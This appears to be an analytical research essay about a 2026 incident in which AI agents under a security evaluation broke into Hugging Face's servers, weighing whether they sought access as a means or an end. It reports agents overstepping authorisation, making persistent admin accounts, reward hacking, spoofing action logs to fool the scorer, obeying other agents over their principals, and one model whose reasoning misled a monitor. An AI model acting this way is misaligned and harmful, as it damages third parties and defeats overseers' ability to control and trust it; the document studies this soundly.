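Many agents had no definite plan for what they would find. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later helped direct the attack, had reasoned that hidden records of earlier attempts might contain something new even if all those attempts had failed. It added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Another agent, which had found credentials for a cloud service, noted that nobody on the board had forbidden their use and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. This exploration resembles the behaviour of Arghal and colleagues' model, which collected keys that opened nothing.

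The agents did use some of what they took. Early on, they gained control of a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. They searched it for solutions and found nothing helpful. But it gave them a more convenient route to the internet, and they later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Did the agents try to keep their access?

The clearest example of persistent access came in June, before the intrusion. On the day agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's software service, they created two administrator accounts within ten minutes of each other. They then installed additions to the service that let agents run commands on it, and used this control until 4 July. Agents shared credentials and commands on the message board, so the access could outlast any single run, and agents that had not helped obtain it could use it.

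OpenAI published a passage of one agent's reasoning from that day. On discovering its new rights, the agent wrote, "Try create user/admin, change ourselves." The passage shows surprise and an immediate intention to create an account, but no plan for later use.

These accounts met the definition of persistent access, but they are weak evidence about whether any agent valued that access for its own sake. In the earlier example with 40 and 60 steps, lasting access was worth setting up for anyone who expected to return at least twice. Here, many agents needed the same service over many days, often to get internet access they weren't supposed to have. An agent that cared only about its task, or about the tasks of the agents around it, had good reason to create a lasting account. An account on a system that none of them had any further use for would be better evidence.

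Inside Hugging Face, the agents built a tool that let them keep sending instructions to servers they had already compromised. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces a day-by-day breakdown of the attack, which lists the work of 13 July under "exfiltration, persistence and cleanup". These three activities together account for 1,130 of roughly 17,600 actions, or about 6%. We can't tell from the label what the agents meant to do with the access.

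One agent, which had taken over from the board's founder and coordinated much of the cheating research, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to exploit. With a connection, agents could have replaced that software with easier versions they had built. The coordinator assigned other agents to look for one, and they found none. Wijk and colleagues report that the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although agents had already gained extensive access to Hugging Face. We would expect this if access was only a means to an end. But the record of the coordinator's run ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget or finished.

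Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials on 13 July, which resembled the test of removing an agent's database account. Wijk and colleagues quote only a few reactions, none of them dramatic. One agent considered making a new credential for a different service, found that it lacked the access, and decided to wait. Another thought the server was overloaded and also waited. A third told the board that its credential no longer worked and declared that line of work dead.

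None of these agents fought to get back in. But the second agent expected its access to return, so its waiting isn't evidence that it didn't care about losing access. The first would apparently have replaced its credential if it could. On the same day, other agents returned to OpenAI's software service and regained administrator rights over it. Wijk and colleagues are not sure what, if anything, the agents used those rights for. Knowing this would be especially useful, because if the agents worked to obtain the rights and then left them unused, it would be harder to explain the rights as a means to passing a test.

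The final episode shows that access can last without any agent maintaining it. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model came across secret keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service. They used these to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. OpenAI points out that agents that could create new credentials whenever they liked didn't need to keep anything running inside the system. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the first group left the material for the second.

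The agents of 19 July gained control of an OpenAI research cluster and created an administrator account at 16:48. According to OpenAI's timeline, somebody deleted the agents' additions to the cluster at 17:11. The agents probably did this themselves, since OpenAI's staff only began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 17:34, an agent solved a test challenge in the intended way.

We would not expect an agent that wanted to keep its access to the cluster to delete its own additions, though the agents could have been trying to hide their traces. They also did not delete everything. OpenAI had to delete the new administrator account that night, and responders removed 22 accounts that models had created. The agents may have just neglected to clean these up, as with the unsold shares in the investment simulation.

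### Agents that ended their own runs

Some agents ended their own runs early, which we would not expect if they had valued their survival or even just more running time. They did this to help the group learn how the scorer worked, submitting their answers early and leaving behind a device that would report what the scorer did. Other experiments risked crashing an agent or destroying the software it had to exploit. The organisers looked for volunteers, usually agents with little budget left.

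One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer, which believed its own task was already lost, agreed. Another agent accepted a request to try something that might crash it beyond recovery, and promised to report back. Its record ends right after the experiment, and within about ten minutes the other agents were warning one another not to repeat it.

Most of the agents that Wijk and colleagues describe considered themselves poisoned and expected to fail whatever they did. By ending the run, they gave up running time but, as they saw it, little chance of passing. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated because stopping "forfeits our chance", then reasoned that its own prospects might be close to zero anyway and agreed to stop. An agent that valued running for its own sake should have been reluctant even with no hope of passing, because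 it still had a great deal of time to lose.

Agents that still expected to pass could be more careful. The agent that first proposed these experiments prepared one for the end of its own run. It put the chance that the experiment would help it pass at less than 5%, and the risk of ruining its submission at perhaps more than 20%, so it removed the device minutes before submitting. Submitting ended its run, so it was evidently willing to let the run end but not to risk failing.

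One case looks more like reluctance to stop. An agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but then decided that fairness required it to go ahead. This could show a weak preference for continuing, but it could equally show a preference for keeping the means to finish a task, or the agent may have been repeating a familiar way of writing about sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the agent went through with the experiment.

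Like the sacrifices, the agents' treatment of their own memories suggests that they treated both memory and running time as means of passing the test. Sometimes a technical fault returned an agent's computer to an earlier state, erasing the recent part of its record and the agent's memory of that period. Some agents saved notes on the board so that they could carry on afterwards. But some poisoned agents tried to cause such a reset deliberately, hoping to erase the evidence that they had seen the flag. They were willing to lose part of their memory if this improved their chances of passing.

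### Helping other agents

The agents' willingness to help each other is the hardest part of the episode to explain if each agent was pursuing its own task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when sharing didn't improve their own chances of success. They noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the group's work and little explicit trading. One agent, preparing an experiment whose results it would never see, remarked that it would be "altruistic" to do it anyway.

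Some of this help also benefited the agent that gave it. Agents with impossible tasks were all looking for a general way past the scorer, so an agent could gain from research that others did with its information. That can't explain why an agent about to end its run would help. A more likely explanation is the models' training in teamwork, which OpenAI believes carried over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. The agents may also have been following orders rather than being generous. One volunteer reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective".

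An agent could change what it was pursuing partway through a run to help or obey another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more right to authorise the action than it did. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the four patterns behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

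A group of agents can want access for reasons that don't come from any one agent's task. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the collective. One observed that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is the closest the intrusion came to the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents still sought access as a means, but their goal ("help the others") had become so vague that almost nothing they found could show they no longer needed the access. To an observer, such an agent may look much like one that wants access for its own sake.

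An agent gathering access for the group should hand it over, while one that wanted to hold access itself would have reason to be more secretive. These agents handed it over. The one that found the Hugging Face credentials posted them immediately, although sharing a stolen credential with hundreds of others makes it more likely that the owner will notice and revoke it. The board's founder gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that considered keeping a method off the board, in case the swarm's activity caused someone to fix the weakness, but only until it had used the method to read the record it was looking for.

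### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them could state the human norm against breaking in, although Newport suggested that they lacked a reliable understanding of it. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. In the records that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often described their own behaviour as unintended, and the researchers found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

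Most agents joined the attack anyway. Of 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its two reasons match the main influences already described, the lack of a legitimate way to pass and the example of other agents. It did not give wanting access as a reason.

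A minority of the agents refused. One that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. An agent that found it could send email from the Modal customer's program asked the board for permission to write politely to the owner of a private dataset and request access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

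The agents were willing to break into a company's servers but balked at sending a misleading email. This looks more like a collection of separately learned habits, only some of which the situation triggered, than an effort to gain access by any available means.

The agents rarely thought of telling a human. A search of all the records found between three and six in which an agent considered it, and none in which an agent did it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of the task, or saw no way to do it. Like OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that nearly all the agents' deception was aimed at automated systems rather than people. The few exceptions included malicious changes to Hugging Face's code with innocent-looking descriptions. An agent planning to keep its access for the long term would have had good reason to worry about human investigators, because they were the most likely to take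 it away.

### Task difficulty, effort and the harness

Whether an agent got involved depended heavily on its circumstances. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The share of impossible tasks may be lower in OpenAI's evaluation, because its scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent found it.

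An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had as much reason to seek it during an easy task as during an impossible one. The concentration on unsolved tasks therefore suggests that agents looked for other routes because the permitted one had failed. But an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so it also has less time to find a message board. OpenAI could test whether time explains the difference by giving agents solvable tasks that take just as long and counting how many look for other routes.

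Time also complicates the second finding, that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products offer, to measure the most they could do. An agent that reasons for longer has more time to exhaust the permitted methods and find something it shouldn't. It could therefore be more likely to join the board even if its inclination to break rules stayed the same from hour to hour. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of finding the board in any hour has about a 38% chance of finding it within 24 hours.

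OpenAI later found that a commercial harness and system prompt could cut such break-ins more than 100-fold. This is harder to explain by opportunity, because the exercise was the same and an agent given an impossible task should have been just as stuck. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents in these experiments had a message board where other agents urged them on. In July, messages from peers seem to have overcome some agents' doubts, and such messages might also weaken the effect of a system prompt.

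In July, an agent with an impossible task had no obvious acceptable way to stop. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should allow a fairly direct test of what such agents are after. If the agents' objective was to pass and access was only a means, agents that can earn credit by reporting a broken task should mostly report it and leave other people's systems alone. If they report it and break in anyway, the wish to pass will not explain the break-in.

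## How do an agent's objectives differ from a human attacker's motives?

Investigators of a human break-in also ask what the intruder was after, and they have standard lists of motives. One of the best known is in STIX, a common format for sharing information about attacks. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025) lists ten: personal gain, organisational gain, ideology, revenge, dominance, notoriety, personal satisfaction (such as curiosity or thrills), coercion, accident and unpredictability.

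The list closely follows one from Intel. Intel's security team first left motives out because it thought defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. Casey (2015) explains in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* that the team changed its mind because motives help predict what attackers will take and how long they will keep trying. Mobsters mostly take what they can easily turn into cash. A spy motivated by nationalism may work quietly for years, while a vandal who attacks for fun soon loses interest. Some motives also suggest remedies, such as counselling for an employee with a grievance.

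Money is by far the most common motive. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual report on data breaches, covers more than 22,000 breaches and puts financial gain well ahead of espionage. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security company's summary of the report, gives the shares as 88% and 13%. These add up to more than 100%, presumably because one breach can have several motives. Espionage may be more common than the figures suggest, since spies try to avoid notice, while ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid.

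Casey assumed that attackers "are human", which was reasonable in 2015. Only some of what he says about motives still applies when an agent carries out the attack.

### Humans and agents compared

| | Human attacker | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Money, status, revenge or a salary | A completed task, but nothing it can keep |
| How long the aim lasts | Hours to years | Usually one run, unless notes or instructions pass it on |
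| After the task ends | May return, or sell the access | The loop stops; any account stays open for whoever finds it |
| Punishment | May fear prison or fines | Can't go to prison, but may respond to the prospect of failing |
| Boredom and fatigue | Slows down or loses interest | Doesn't tire, but may run out of budget or lose track of instructions |
| Choice of target | Depends on money, grievance, belief or an employer | Depends on the task or an operator |
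| Knowing the act is wrong | Restrains some people | Restrains some runs |

Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects to lose. If a thief could make $10,000 from a break-in but had a 10% chance of losing $200,000, the average loss would be $20,000, and a sensible thief would stay away. An agent has no money or freedom to lose. Its operator could threaten to switch it off, but that would probably have done little to deter some of the agents in the July 2026 intrusion, which ended their own runs to help others.

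The threat of losing credit did partly deter the July agents, though. They expected the scorer to check their methods, so they held back from submitting answers they had got by cheating. But they then tried to disguise the cheating instead of going back to honest work. Audits likewise lead some taxpayers to keep better records and others to hide their money more carefully.

Retraining a model after it misbehaves differs from deterrence because it changes what the model tends to do rather than making it expect a penalty.

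Fatigue is a clearer difference. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes attackers who first worked by hand and made typing errors, while security software blocked every harmful program they tried. The next day they submitted long, error-free commands, apparently written by AI, for almost two hours. Within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving through the retailer's network. The AI seems to have supplied the skill and stamina, but the determination came from the people, who had to decide to come back.

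A defender may be able to outlast a bored vandal, but can't expect an agent to get bored. But an agent may stop abruptly when its budget runs out, even if it is close to succeeding.

Humans and agents don't differ clearly in whether they know an act is wrong. Many human criminals know they are breaking the law, while people who attack for ideological reasons often think they are right. Most of the July agents went ahead even though many had written that the attack was out of bounds, but a minority refused. Since nearly all of them ran on the same model, its restraint is better described as a tendency that varies between runs than as a fixed moral commitment.

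That tendency still matters to attackers, who often put some effort into getting around it. They would have little reason to do so if a model's training never hindered them.

### When people supply the motive

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of what data to keep.

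The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies, told Claude it was helping to test defences, and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database, creating an account that would allow later access, downloading the results and sorting them by intelligence value. A human then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Anthropic lists the new account among Claude's autonomous actions but doesn't quote the prompts, so the operators may have asked for such accounts, or Claude may have treated them as a normal part of a penetration test (a simulated attack that a company commissions to find its weaknesses).

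Anthropic found evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it was after. The access served a spying organisation that intended to return, so what Claude did in those few hours doesn't show that Claude itself wanted a way back in.

### When an operator leaves the agent to work alone

People can also supply a motive once and then let an agent act without them. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that Symantec discovered by setting up a fake, unprotected AI service to attract attackers. The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, including stealing credentials, mining cryptocurrency and reinfecting systems it had compromised. It was also designed to run on other people's AI services, which saved its operators money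 and made them harder to identify or ban.

The agent in Symantec's case had instructions to mine cryptocurrency, so we can explain the mining without supposing that the agent wanted the money. Lasting access benefits its operators financially, because a hijacked machine earns them money only while they control it. ROME, a coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, is harder to explain because nobody had asked it to mine and its developers named nobody who would benefit.

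Written instructions can also outlast the motive behind them. A hired human would probably stop working when the pay stopped, but a running agent could in principle keep reinfecting machines until it lost access to computing power, even if its operators lost interest or the police arrested them.

Symantec captured the agent's full instructions in the summer of 2026, but its fake service didn't run the agent's tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of how reliably the agent would have carried them out.

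Other criminals seem to work similarly. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that criminals have adopted Artex, a penetration-testing platform that lets an attacker set an objective and leave agents to pursue it. Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* describes an agent that, according to the security company Sysdig, stole credentials, set up lasting access and destroyed data on its own. Any ransom would presumably have gone to the people who launched the agent.

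### When nobody intends an attack

In the July intrusion, no human seems to have wanted lasting access. The agents used it to try to pass a test and, in some cases, to help one another.

The STIX list doesn't fit this case well. "Accidental" describes someone who means no harm but causes it by accident, which suits OpenAI's staff better than agents that knew they were attacking another company. "Unpredictable" covers acts without an identifiable reason, but most of the agents gave reasons. The list in VERIS, the scheme Verizon uses, is a little more helpful. The version Maroney posted to an OASIS mailing list includes fear, fun, grudges and convenience. Convenience is probably the closest match, since the agents were looking for an easier way to pass. STIX also allows analysts to add their own terms, so they could add "task completion".

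Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* argues that for a defender it is "almost beside the point" whether such an intruder is an attacker, an autonomous agent or a security exercise, because the way into the system exists regardless. That is reasonable when deciding which weakness to fix, but the difference matters when deciding whom to contact. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, whereas a ransomware gang would be unlikely to help end its own attack.

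### Can a defender profile an agent?

Defenders can profile an agent that has no greed, grudge or politics if they have something else that helps predict what it will do. Its task and scoring may do that rather well. In July the agents were trying to pass a security test, and the only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was challenge solutions. A grievance can be much less informative. Casey considers disgruntled people very difficult to predict, because they may turn to sabotage, theft, fraud, violence or embarrassing the organisation.

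This kind of profile has limits, because an agent's task is probably more useful for predicting what it will finally take than which systems it will pass through on the way. Someone who knew the task could have expected the agents to look for answers and information about the scorer, but not to look for them on Hugging Face or to use a Modal customer's program as a base. The agents went to Hugging Face partly because of the credentials they happened to find.

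A profile also has to include what the agents believe about the scoring, which may be wrong. Someone who knew only how OpenAI's scorer worked would have predicted that the agents would submit their answers and stop. Predicting the attack also required knowing that the agents expected a stricter scorer.

Hugging Face knew none of this beforehand, so OpenAI was in a much better position to make the profile. Before testing an agent, a developer could list where answers, earlier attempts and scoring code are stored, then check that the agent can't reach them. This wouldn't catch everything, but it would be more useful than asking whether the agent has a human motive such as a grudge.

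When an agent has a malicious operator, defenders can profile the operator as well. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report that attackers' agents use standard tools but leave distinct traces. The programs in the Sysdig case contained written reasoning about target priorities, which few human intruders would leave behind. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' own machines. Such prompts should be better evidence of what the attackers wanted than anything the agent writes later.

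But agents can hide the habits that identify people. In the attack on the retailer, the typing errors disappeared when the AI took over. Anthropic expects attackers' requests to become a poorer guide to how dangerous they are, and the software they build around a model to become a better one. It gave the 2025 spying campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group used about as many techniques as attackers it rated medium risk.

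### What does it mean to intend an outcome?

Criminal law often distinguishes between outcomes a person intended and outcomes they merely caused. Direct intent means acting to bring about an outcome. Indirect intent covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain, even if they don't want them. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He directly intends to destroy the plane and indirectly intends to kill the passengers, though he gains nothing from their deaths.

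*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of direct intent that applies to machines. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

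In simplified form, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if there is some alternative a′ for which

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

U is how good the result is for the agent on average. Suppose an up-to-date sales report is worth 10 points to an agent, and breaking into a database to get the figures subtracts 2. Breaking in is then worth a net 8 points, and leaving the database alone is worth 0. The table shows what happens if we guarantee each outcome of the break-in.

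| Outcome guaranteed without a break-in | Value of not breaking in | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The report is up to date | 10 | Yes |
| The agent has access to the figures | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The database slows down for other users | 0 | No |
| An account stays open after the report is finished | 0 | No |

The second row implies that an agent can intend to get access without valuing it for its own sake. Ward and colleagues link intention to instrumental goals more generally by proving that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect that outcome and the outcome can affect what the agent values.

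The last row assumes that the account stays open without extra effort. Suppose instead that the agent does extra work to keep it open, which lowers the value of the break-in from 8 to 7 if the lasting account is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent chooses sensibly, the lasting account must be worth at least a point to it, for this job or a later one, and would count as intended under the test. But language models sometimes take steps that serve no purpose, so one such step is weak evidence of intent.

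People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough on its own. Alice might give to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Under the full definition, the outcomes she intends are the smallest set that together explain her choice. If she also ends up on the charity's mailing list, that is still a side effect.

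We rarely know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at the fruit. It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

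The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, naming the explosive made the model recognise the danger or give it more weight. Telling an agent "you already have access" could cause a similar problem, because the agent might stop breaking in because it was reminded of a rule.

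Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural test works best for systems that adapt very well to changes, and that it is unclear how well language models adapt. Their experiments were brief demonstrations on a model that is now old. They are useful mainly as examples of how to ask the question.

### Who intended the July break-in?

By this definition, many of the July agents probably intended to gain access to Hugging Face as a means of passing their test. If someone had given them the scorer's code, most would have had much less reason to attack. But they probably didn't intend the trouble they caused the company. Calling this intent doesn't imply that the agents felt guilty or could stand trial, since criminal law applies to people and companies.

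OpenAI's staff intended the models to attempt a difficult security test. Nothing published suggests that anyone there wanted the models to break into Hugging Face, so direct intent seems ruled out. Indirect intent would require someone to have known that the break-in was almost certain. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity weeks earlier, but noticing it falls far short of foreseeing this attack.

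Two other legal standards don't require anyone to have intended the attack. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The earlier warning signs are much more relevant to these standards than to intent. Whether either applies would depend on who knew what and on the country's law.

Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, argues in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that the people who built the system, tested it with reduced constraints and failed to contain it are accountable for those decisions. He points out that nobody would excuse a bank whose fraud-detection software accidentally froze every customer's account. That seems right, but people can be accountable for harm they didn't intend, as a factory's owners can be for a chemical leak.

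Responsibility is easier to assign in the 2025 spying campaign. Ward and colleagues stress that what an agent intends depends on what it believes. Since the operators told Claude that it was testing defences, it could have intended to enter a database without intending to spy on anyone. The operators intended both, and deceiving Claude doesn't make them less responsible.

The best way to deter attacks therefore depends on the people behind the agent. Criminals and spies may still fear arrest, though they may be harder to find if their agents run on hijacked services. When nobody wanted the attack, a penalty can still give the developer a strong reason to contain its agents properly next time.

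### Where the contrast weakens

Some human attackers have no personal interest in their targets either. Casey's team was surprised by how much an organisation's motives can differ from those of its employees. An analyst at a company that collects other people's data may share its objectives, but most likely does the daily work for a paycheck. A salaried government hacker might likewise create a lasting account because the job calls for it and have no personal wish to use it again, even though the agency wants to return. In this respect, the hacker is quite similar to Claude in the 2025 campaign.

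The employee also has reasons to act that come from his life outside the job. He might sell the account, take a bribe, or resign because he dislikes what his employer is doing. An agent doesn't need money to live, but a new message can easily redirect it. In July, an agent that had paused because it lacked authority went ahead because another agent told it to.

Habit and pressure at work can also lead people to cause breaches without wanting to harm anyone. In Verizon's data, insiders appeared in 12% of breaches, and many of these cases involved mistakes, shortcuts or unapproved workarounds. Someone who copies customer files to a personal account to finish a report over the weekend probably doesn't want to keep the files, and may well forget to delete them on Monday. The July agents had more in common with this employee than with a thief, but they broke into another company to finish their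 task, which most employees wouldn't do.

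## What can the record of a run show about an agent's objective?

In a hypothetical security exercise, an agent has to break into a practice server and retrieve a secret piece of data. The agent gets in, creates an account that will survive a restart, finds the secret and submits it. When the run ends, the account is still open.

At least four objectives fit this record:

- Finishing the task: the agent expected the server to restart, and an account would save it from having to break in again.
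- Pleasing the scorer: it guessed that a grader would give more credit for a thorough break-in.
- Playing a hacker: intruders in its training text create such accounts, so an agent portraying an intruder does too.
- Valuing access: it wanted the account for its own sake.

Many more records of the same exercise wouldn't help much, because all four objectives lead to the same steps whenever an account is useful, in character and easy to create. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues proved a version of it for their formal measure of goal-directedness. An agent may also have several of these objectives at once. Evidence can still make one answer more likely than another without settling the question.

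### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Let M be the hypothesis that an agent uses access only as a means, and F the hypothesis that access is a final goal for it. If E is the evidence, then

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / ( P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | M) × P(M) )

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.9 for M and 0.1 for F. Partway through its task, the agent creates lasting access. We think an agent would do this with probability 0.3 if M is true and 0.6 if F is true. The probability of F becomes

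(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.33 = 0.18

The agent then finishes the task and gives the access up. We think this has a probability of 0.8 under M and only 0.1 under F, so the probability of F falls to

(0.1 × 0.18) / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.03

Giving up the access was stronger evidence than creating it, because giving it up was eight times as likely under M as under F, while creating it was only twice as likely under F as under M.

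If the agent had left the account open instead, the probability of that would have been 0.2 under M and 0.9 under F, and the probability of F would have risen to 0.5. But the figure of 0.2 is right only if agents close 80% of the accounts they no longer need, and they often close fewer. If they close only 30%, the probability of leaving one open under M is 0.7, and the probability of F rises only to 0.22. So before drawing conclusions from an open account, an operator should find out how often the same agent leaves accounts open after ordinary work.

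The example also leaves out some hypotheses. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.7 to the agent using access as a means, 0.2 to it playing a hacker and 0.1 to it valuing access for its own sake. Suppose also that an agent of either of the last two kinds would create an account with probability 0.6. After we see the account, the three probabilities are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. Playing a hacker is still exactly twice as likely as valuing access, and that ratio will stay the same however many accounts the agent creates.

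Many agents doing the same thing can mislead us too. If we saw ten agents create lasting access and treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence, the probability of F in the first example would rise from 0.1 to 0.99. But if nine of them were copying a note the first had left, we would have learned little more than from one. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion constantly read one another's notes.

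### What the agent did

Actions are a good place to start, since a user account that an agent created exists whatever the agent wrote about it. But the record of actions can be wrong, especially when the agent has a reason to change it. During the July intrusion, agents had a reason to make it look to the scorer as if they had solved their tasks in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that some of them learned to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contain clear evidence of this.

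All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the record shows the reply "SPOOFTEST". Successful concealment would be harder to spot, so the investigators can't rule it out. Logs kept by someone else, such as a company the agent has broken into, are a useful check because the agent is less likely to control them.

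The record is also incomplete. When a fault reset an agent's computer, it erased part of the record, and some records end before the agent stopped. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. That is enough to show what most agents were working on, but it is weaker evidence that an agent never went back to an account, because the missing part could include one short visit.

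### Do chains of thought state the real causes?

An agent's chain of thought sometimes includes a reason for what it does next, but there is fairly good evidence that these stated reasons are often incomplete. If an agent writes "the server may restart, so we need an account" and then creates one, the possible restart may be only part of why it did so.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as the answer a person had given. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the model mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody has said how often we should expect a model to mention a hint, so the figure doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. Their objection is fair, but the result still means that we can't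 rule out a cause just because the chain of thought omits it.

Newer work also supports this. For example, the OpenAI checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested took actions aimed at the grader somewhat more often than they wrote about graders.

Training can make a model's chain of thought a less reliable guide to its intentions. Summerfield and colleagues cite work in which researchers monitored models' chains of thought to prevent reward hacking, and the models apparently learned to leave their intentions out. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought for reasons like this. The July agents put a lot of effort into changing the record of their actions, but they do not seem to have tried to change their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. One agent wondered,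 "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agents' chains of thought are therefore probably more candid than those of a model that has learned to produce acceptable reasoning.

Even a candid chain of thought may not show why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines a run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. If that belief had been controlling its actions, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have made it stop, but only unambiguous evidence did. When it saw signs that the systems were real, the model sometimes wrote that its next step would work either way. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

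So the model could interpret the evidence better than it did during the task, which supports Anthropic's view that its reasoning was biased. The model's activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Anthropic also tested a newer automated monitor on the record, and the model's reasoning misled it into believing that the systems were simulated and letting the attack pass.

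Whether a chain of thought is true is a separate question from whether it affects what the agent does, though people often confuse the two. In his newsletter Contraptions, the writer Venkatesh Rao suggests a way to test whether it affects the agent's actions. An experimenter changes the agent's written reasoning, keeps everything else as similar as possible and sees whether its later actions change. If the agent acts the same way when the reasoning is replaced with "working on it", the original words had little effect. In our example, someone could delete the sentence about the restart and count how many agents still create the account.

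A statement can pass this test and still be false. Hundreds of the July agents acted for days on a false belief in a strict scorer.

### Asking the agent

Researchers can also ask the agent why it created the account. Anthropic asked the models in its incidents follow-up questions, with mixed results. One internal research model readily acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased. Claude Mythos 5 answered inconsistently, sometimes admitting that its actions might have had real consequences. It was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers said that no outside observer would see its answers.

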